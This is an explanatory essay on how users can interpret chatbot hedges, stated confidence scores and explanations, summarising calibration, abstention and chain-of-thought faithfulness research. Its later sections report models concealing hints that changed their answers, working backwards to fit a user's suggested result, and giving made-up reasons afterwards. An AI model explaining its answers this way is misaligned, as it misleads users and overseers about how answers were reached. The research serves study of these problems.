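The most useful part of a chatbot's tone may be doubt that it raises unprompted about a particular question. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested declined to answer or asked for clarification on 33.7% of the questions that lacked a key detail, but on only 1.7% of the complete ones. Most of the complete questions that drew such a reply were also faulty, because they referred to answer options that the models could not see.

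This is much stronger than the ratio of 2.2 for ordinary hedges, but detecting a missing detail is easier than detecting a factual error. A model can often identify a missing detail from the question, but it has to assess its own knowledge to identify an error in its answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that current models do this too poorly to decline only when they would be wrong. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by having it decline questions would mean discarding more than half of its right answers.

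If that model answered 100 questions, it would get 75 right and 25 wrong. To reach a 5% error rate among the answers it gives, it would have to withhold about 38 right answers and 23 wrong ones, so about 62% of the withheld answers would have been right. "I don't know" is therefore a good reason to look elsewhere, but not to conclude that the chatbot's best guess is false. It also keeps the user from accepting a wrong answer.

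Users learn much less when the chatbot doesn't express doubt. In puzzle conversations, Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, and usually acted even when they were most uncertain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* also reports that most leading models rarely decline to answer.

When a chatbot expresses a specific doubt, it makes sense to follow it up, for example by supplying a missing detail or looking up a date it was unsure about. An ordinary hedge is a weaker reason to check, and a disclaimer that appears on every answer is no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If the stakes justify a check, a confident, fluent or friendly tone is not a good reason to skip it.

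## Asking the chatbot how sure it is

A user can also ask the chatbot how likely its answer is to be right. It will usually give a number, such as 85%, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Few people ask for one, according to the survey by Warren and colleagues. The advantage of a number over a confident tone is that anyone with enough answers can test it. If a chatbot gives 85% to a thousand answers, about 850 of them should be right.

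### Calibration and discrimination

A chatbot's confidence ratings are perfectly calibrated if they match its accuracy at every level, so that 60% of the answers it marks "60%" are right, 90% of those it marks "90%", and so on. The ratings discriminate if right answers tend to get higher ones than wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. A chatbot that gives every answer an 80% rating and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing which answers to check because right and wrong answers get the same one.

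Researchers use three scores to measure these properties:

- **Brier score.** Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract that from the stated confidence, square the difference, and average over all the answers. Lower is better.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE).** Group the answers by stated confidence. In each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. Then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.
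- **AUROC.** Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher number, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three chatbots each answer ten questions and get eight right.

| Chatbot | Confidence in its 8 right answers | Confidence in its 2 wrong answers | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
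|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Chatbot A's eight right answers each add (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and its two wrong ones each add 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 1.6. Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16. For chatbot B, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points in the group marked 95% and 85 points in the group marked 85%, so the ECE is (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.85) / 10 = 0.21. B has the worst calibration of the three, but a user who checked its two least confident answers would find both mistakes.

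A chatbot gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the chatbot states q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The first term is zero when q equals p. The second doesn't depend on q and is largest when p is 50%, so a chatbot can score poorly just because its chances are about even on many of the questions.

### What the model knows and what it states

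The model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates any other text, so the percentage need not match the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

Those internal probabilities can be well calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues explain that pretraining tends to make them so. But good calibration doesn't prevent hallucinations. A pretrained model that has never seen someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which accurately reflects its ignorance. The software then picks one of those dates at random, and the user sees it stated as fact.

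*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared internal and stated confidence in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The model got 57% of 1,000 trivia questions right but stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers. Its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). The spread of the model's probabilities for its first token was a better guide (0.70), and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity was better still (up to 0.84). The model therefore contained much more information about its own errors than its stated confidence conveyed, but most users have no access to that information.

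Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three small reasoning models. Stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and was mostly high even for wrong answers. The researchers then trained one of the models with a reward for a low Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly shifted among a few high confidence levels until they roughly matched its accuracy on average. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

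This kind of training can reinforce only the confidence levels the model produces, and the model rarely produced low ones. When the researchers first trained it on examples covering the full range of confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. So developers can make stated confidence more informative, at least in small models.

### Willingness to answer

A chatbot can also show doubt by declining to answer. Whether it declines depends on how sure it is and how sure it has to be before it answers, and training can change either.

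The usual scoring sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero, so it rewards guessing however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. This scoring doesn't necessarily distort the confidence a model states, since the model could guess and honestly give its answer a 20% chance of being right. But developers get no credit for making that 20% estimate accurate.

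Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test will score it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA and told them how their answers would be scored. They described the penalty for wrong answers as partial credit for declining, which creates the same incentive. The models declined more often as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, telling the models the scoring rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46.

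All four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 9 means fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. A user who writes "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" can expect more refusals, but fewer than 90% of the remaining answers may be right.

### How often leading models guess

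*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes results for new models, including a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

The rate is calculated only from the questions the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining or giving a partly right one. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

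The rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also answered slightly more questions correctly, so it had not simply become more cautious. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its figures are not strictly comparable with September's.

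We can estimate the number of right and wrong answers from the published results. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59 right answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%.

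Excluding partly right answers, about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were wrong, compared with about 24% of Claude Fable 5.1's. When Gemini 4 Carbon answers a question rather than declining, its answer is therefore more likely to be right, even though Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly. The test is meant to be hard, so these figures don't show how often either model is wrong on everyday questions.

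### Testing the stated number

Most chatbots will give a number for how confident they are in almost any answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the chance that each answer was right. The questions were of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One volunteer took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question.

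The table shows results for six of the test-takers. The last column shows the Brier score each would have got if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Test-taker | Right answers | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
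| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models scored slightly better than the volunteer. That isn't much evidence that models judge their own answers better than people do, because the test included only one person and the gap was smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. The volunteer also improved more than either model did over a baseline of giving every answer the same confidence.

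The researchers compared the models with a baseline that picks an option at random and states 25% each time, which gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because a guesser who knows that it is guessing gets a fairly good score. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the baseline, but its numbers were more informative than stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse on both comparisons. Nearly all of its numbers were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little connection with whether it was right.

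Within each generation, larger models had better Brier scores, where lower is better, than smaller ones. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.117 and 0.121 at higher settings. The same "90%" can therefore mean different things from a company's largest model and its small, fast one. The test covers only short multiple-choice questions and leaves out the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

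### Predicting success on unsolved problems

Before a chatbot starts a task, a user may also want to know whether it can do it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could predict this in mathematics. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each one. They excluded 13 that had already been solved or had faulty wording. The model then spent up to three weeks on the problems, and the researchers used proof-checking software to verify its solutions.

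For the remaining 87 problems, the model estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every problem, and its expected calibration error was 0.513.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
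| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems the model solved. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, whereas a random selection of 17 would have included about 1.8 solved problems on average. Four of the nine solved problems had an estimate that high, compared with 13 of the 78 unsolved ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. These figures are rough because the model solved only nine problems, some of them using related arguments.

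The model chose the problems itself, which probably made its overconfidence look worse. Any list of problems that a model rates as promising will include many that it overrated, and the experiment didn't test how it would rate problems that someone else picked. But a mathematician who asks a chatbot for promising problems faces the same selection effect.

The estimates also concerned future success, whereas a user who asks "How sure are you?" is asking about an existing answer. The model often found a promising first step and overestimated its chance of completing the proof. Despite its high estimates, it reported only partial progress on the 75 problems that remained open.

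### How people read the number

Even a well-calibrated number helps only if the user knows what it measures. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs in which a chatbot displayed its confidence. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant:

- Some took it as the chance that the answer was right.
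- Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate.
- Another reading was that it showed how much of the answer came from the cited source.
- One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

These readings lead to different decisions. Someone who reads 85% as the chance that an answer is right expects about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while someone who reads it as the share of the content that is correct expects most answers to contain a mistake. If the number only measures agreement with a source, the source could still be wrong. The last of these readings gives people a reason not to check at all. Several participants switched between readings during a single interview. Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact, although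 some objected that nobody had explained how the chatbot calculated them.

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw icons of sources, sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator. The researchers paired both high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the indicators in this experiment gave no information about accuracy.

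The confidence shown was arbitrary. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. Whether the answer was right affected ratings by about the same amount, and both effects were small. Even with low confidence, the average rating was above the middle of the scale.

The format made little difference. Before people learned whether the answer was right, trust was highest with confidence labels, closely followed by source icons, and lowest with percentages. No two formats differed reliably in how accurate the answer seemed. People were most satisfied with the information they had for judging the answer when they saw sources with a sentence about confidence, but their satisfaction doesn't measure how well they judged it.

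The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, and the differences in trust between formats disappeared. Correctness now mattered far more, with trust rising by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale when the answer was right and falling by about 1.4 when it was wrong. On average, trust fell somewhat more among people who had seen high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious numbers may be safer because people react harshly to a confident mistake. But numbers that are too cautious can also mislead people into rejecting right answers.

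This experiment probably understates how useful stated confidence can be. Participants had no decision to make and saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare a 30% answer with an 85% one.

### Using the number to rank answers

A chatbot's confidence scores don't have to be as accurate for comparing its answers as they do for use as probabilities. A user deciding which answers to check first needs only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter if they are all 20 points too high.

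Cacioli's later training of Gemma 3 4B shows the difference. He tried to teach the model to state lower confidence on questions that it tended to get wrong in repeated attempts. His planned version failed because it used only questions that the model usually got right. In a second, exploratory version, he included the rest. The model then gave almost every answer either 5% or 95%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Wrong answers (approx.) |
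|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% | 384 |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% | 114 |

The 5% and 95% labels are both off by more than 17 percentage points as probabilities, but they work fairly well for choosing which answers to check. A user who checked only the answers marked 5% would find about 384 of the 498 mistakes, whereas checking the same number of answers at random would find about 248. But nearly a quarter of the answers marked 95% would still be wrong. The training also reduced the model's accuracy on these questions by 7.5 percentage points.

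Stated confidence is therefore most useful to someone who has many short factual answers from the same large, recent model and can check only some of them. They can ask for a confidence number with each answer and check the lowest-rated ones first. Asking at the start is better, because pressure from the user can make a model's confidence less reliable, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. Numbers from different chatbots shouldn't be ranked together, since one model's 80% may correspond to another's 60%.

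Stakes still come first: an answer about a medicine needs checking before answers for a quiz, whatever their numbers.

A user with only one answer can't use the chatbot's stated confidence to rank it against others, so they have to treat the number as a probability. This is risky unless someone has tested that model on similar questions. A low number is still a reason to look further, but the model may give "95%" for nearly everything.

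## Asking for the reasoning: does it show how the answer was reached?

Users can't learn from a percentage why a chatbot gave its answer, so some ask for the reasoning. When a colleague says she recommends a phone plan because it costs the least over a year, we learn something about the plan, and we also assume that the cost led her to recommend it. Researchers have tested whether the reasons a chatbot gives are what led to its answer.

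### What the user gets

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which of two phone plans is cheaper. The reasoning can take several forms:

- Before answering, the model may write a chain of thought in which it works out the cost of each plan.
- The app may display a summary of that chain of thought. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead of the raw text.
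- After the answer, the user may ask "Why did you say that?" and get a new account.
- Any of these texts may contain an argument, such as two monthly prices multiplied by twelve, that the user can check without knowing how the model got its answer.

The chain of thought, the summary and the later account all seem to describe what happened inside the model. Such an explanation is faithful if it names what produced the answer, and a rationalization if it is plausible but doesn't reflect what produced the answer. The argument about prices can be sound in either case.

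Someone who trusts an answer because of the chatbot's stated reasons is assuming that those reasons produced the answer, that they are good reasons, and that they leave out nothing important. A user who can fully check whether the reasons are good hardly needs the other two assumptions. But people often ask for reasons because they can't check the answer, and then they treat the explanation as a record of careful work.

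### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by giving the model a reason to change its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this test, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models solved multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A. On a new question, the models then wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern.

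Chua and colleagues tested nine such biases on GPT-3.5. In one example, the model reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, but when biased toward a different answer, it reasoned that oil breaks down and increases them. The researchers read 1,040 answers in which GPT-3.5 or a retrained version of it followed a bias. For most of the biases, the reasoning never mentioned the bias. When the bias was a user's suggested answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned the suggestion 4% of the time.

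Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger experiment on 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models. It had four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is the answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

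The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of them, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. A separate, rougher count was based on a search for words from the hint in the reasoning and in the final answer.

| Model | Reasoning shows that the answer depended on the hint | Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
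|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 69.7% | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Young reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found much lower rates in 2025. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice as high, probably because the hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The model may also have changed.

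The definition makes a large difference. When the hint was the professor's opinion, 97.3% of the models' reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only 53.9% showed that the answer depended on that opinion.

The models also acknowledged some hints less often than others. Claude judged that they acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Opinions and earlier answers are much more common in ordinary chats than leaked answer keys.

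Young suggests that the models recognize the influence of a hint and then suppress it in the final answer. A simpler possible explanation is that many final answers left out the hint just because they were short, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer misses most mentions of the hint.

Suppose a hint sways 20 of every 100 answers, and the other 80 never mention one. At the average rate for final answers, about 6 of the 20 swayed answers mention the hint and 14 don't. An answer that mentions no hint then still has about a 15% chance of having been swayed, compared with 20% before the user read it. If the user could read the full reasoning and it didn't mention a hint either, the chance would fall to about 3%.

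Chance variation makes these experiments less conclusive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations, like answers, can vary from one run to the next, so a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Some of the models in Young's experiment may have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for them to acknowledge. Young reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero, but asked each version of a question only once.

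### Contradictory answers with plausible reasons

Explanations can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina (no), and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river (yes).

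Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions. Its explanation for the first answer was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, so the river can't be further south. Its explanation for the second was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might accept it, but if the model had applied the first one consistently, it would have answered yes to the second question.

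The researchers asked each question ten times to separate such patterns from chance. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.5% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs and 7.4% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were unfaithful. Some reasoning models had far lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

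Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls, which could produce contradictions without any rationalization. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because they found traces of the lean toward yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began. They call this evidence preliminary.

The low rates show that better models seldom contradict themselves in this way, but their explanations could still be unfaithful more often than these rates suggest. A model can answer both questions consistently and still give reasons that played no part in its answers.

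### Adding one way and explaining another

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They identified patterns of activity inside the model that represented recognizable ideas, traced how these affected one another, and suppressed some of them to see whether the output changed as expected.

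To add 36 and 59, the model used two processes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues say the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of how they add, which were in its training text. Its own method of adding developed during training without anyone describing it. If this is right, we should expect unfaithful explanations wherever a model works differently from a person, even if nothing in its training encouraged it to mislead.

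The model's explanation correctly proves that 36 + 59 = 95, although it doesn't describe how the model got the answer. Anyone who can add can check the proof, so the mismatch doesn't make the answer less certain.

In a test described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. The paper describes this reasoning as motivated. It describes the reasoning as faithful on an easier problem, which required the square root of 64 and where the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

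The two pieces of reasoning could look equally careful to a reader. But these are selected cases from one model released in 2024, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases show that such mismatches happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

### Asking "why?" afterwards

A user who asks for reasons after the answer relies on the model to describe accurately what it has already done. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this with three models. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. Then they inserted a reason to leave him out into the model's reasoning, as though the model had written it. Some reasons were absurd, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible,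 such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

Inserting the reasons cut the share of lists that included the expected item from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason. The researchers then asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Gave the absurd reason when asked | Gave the plausible reason when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
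| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The models usually gave another respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The rates may be too low, because they appear to include lists that still contained the item. This could matter for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item in 44% of its lists after a plausible reason. It can't explain the results for absurd reasons, because DeepSeek-R1 would have given the absurd reason only about 7% of the time even if every list that kept the item were excluded.

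In this experiment, the model's written reasoning included the true reason. Often the true reason isn't written anywhere, and a model could give it only by detecting something about its internal activity. Researchers disagree about how far models can do this.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity that a concept produces in a model, added that activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and that other details in their reports may be made up.

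In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model could pass this test just by detecting that something was unusual. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four publicly downloadable models often reported these as injections too. People outside Anthropic can't access the internal activity of the model Lindsey used, so the researchers couldn't repeat the test on it, and the result for Claude is still open to dispute.

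Other findings are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model that had been trained on records of that behavior. But in another experiment, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have special access to their own tendencies, but that this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. *Don't Ask* (2026) adds that asking a model to rate its internal state can disturb that state, which makes the rating unreliable.

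Even the favorable results give little reason to rely on a chatbot's explanation of how it reached an answer. Noticing one injected concept, or predicting its own behavior, is much easier for a model than identifying everything that led to a particular answer.

People aren't fully reliable about their own reasons either. Singh and colleagues, citing 1977 work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, say that people often confabulate, or invent explanations of their own behavior without realizing it. So a colleague's sincere account of their reasons may be false, and a chatbot's false account doesn't show that it is trying to deceive. But a colleague at least solves problems in roughly the way people describe, while a chatbot can describe the same method after using a quite different one, as in the addition example.

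### When the answer depends on the written steps

The written reasoning can still contribute to the answer. A model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as a person does on paper. Hao and colleagues' experiment shows that changing the written reasoning can change the answer. Anthropic also reports that longer reasoning often produces better answers. The text can have this benefit without being a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

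The steps seem to matter more on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On other questions, the model may settle on an answer early and keep writing long after. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half probably didn't help produce it.

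Written reasoning may be most faithful on long, hard problems, where it is also hardest for a user to check every step. Even then, the model may not be using the words in the sense a reader takes from them. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from a different test, of whether they help predict what a model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictors guessed a model's answers to related questions, with or without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations helped for every model, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. If a predictor would otherwise get 30 out of 100 wrong, that leaves about 20. The explanations therefore contain real information about how models decide, although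 most of the prediction errors remain, and an answer that can be predicted may still be wrong.

### Getting more from "why?"

Asking for the reasoning before the answer is better than asking for it afterward. When Chua and colleagues put a wrong answer into GPT-3.5's side of a conversation and asked it to explain its reasoning, it ended up with that answer 33 percentage points more often than it would have otherwise. Reasoning models already work through a problem before they answer, so asking them for steps may add less. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites cases in which asking for an explanation made a model less accurate.

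Users can also test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat reasoning as faithful if it correctly implies how the model's answer will change when the question does. If a chatbot says it chose a phone plan for its low roaming charges, the user can ask again in a new chat with the plans' roaming charges made equal. If it still recommends the same plan, the charges probably weren't decisive, although the result of a single repeat could also be due to chance.

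The most useful reasons are ones the user can check, such as a price, a calculation or a contract term. Asking "why?" can bring these out, or reveal that the chatbot misunderstood the question or assumed something false. But something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the user's own opinion, may still have influenced the answer. If the user can't check any of the reasons, they are at best weak evidence that the answer is right.

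## Reading the reasoning: does it inform people or only persuade them?

An explanation can be useful even if it misreports how the chatbot reached its answer. If wrong answers come with visibly worse explanations, readers can use the explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers test this by showing people answers with and without explanations and recording which answers they accept.

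Suppose that people who see only the answers accept 60 of 100 right ones and 50 of 100 wrong ones. An informative explanation helps them tell the two apart, for example by raising the first number to 75 and lowering the second to 35. A persuasive explanation raises both, say to 80 and 70. People then accept more right answers, but their acceptance is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Its likelihood ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, compared with 1.2 for the answers alone and 2.1 for the informative explanation.

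### Five versions of an exam answer

Palod and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using questions from an engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 high school graduates, who had enough background to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other four groups, also of 25, each saw one kind of explanation as well:

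- **Full reasoning:** the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1, the model that answered the questions.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of that reasoning, similar to what leading chatbots display.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards.
- **Two-sided explanation:** arguments for and against the answer, also from another model.

The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the two acceptance rates.

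| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

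The paper concludes that full reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but in these figures false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. One-sided explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted.

People judged 60.4% of answers correctly when they saw either full reasoning or two-sided explanations, compared with 53.8% when they saw the answer alone. The abstract, however, describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

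People scored the same with full reasoning as with two-sided explanations, but for different reasons. Full reasoning led them to accept more right answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Two-sided explanations had a smaller effect on right answers but led people to reject more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it were right 80% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge about 69% of answers correctly with full reasoning and 65% with two-sided explanations.

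These comparisons are uncertain because each group had only about 200 judgments, so chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 10 points in accuracy between two groups. The experiment can't show which kind of explanation is best, but it suggests that none of them helps much. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, the answers that readers accept are right about 82% of the time without an explanation and 85% with full reasoning or a two-sided explanation.

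People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those explanations afterwards. For the full reasoning, the only text that came from the model's own work on the problem, the figure was 56.5%.

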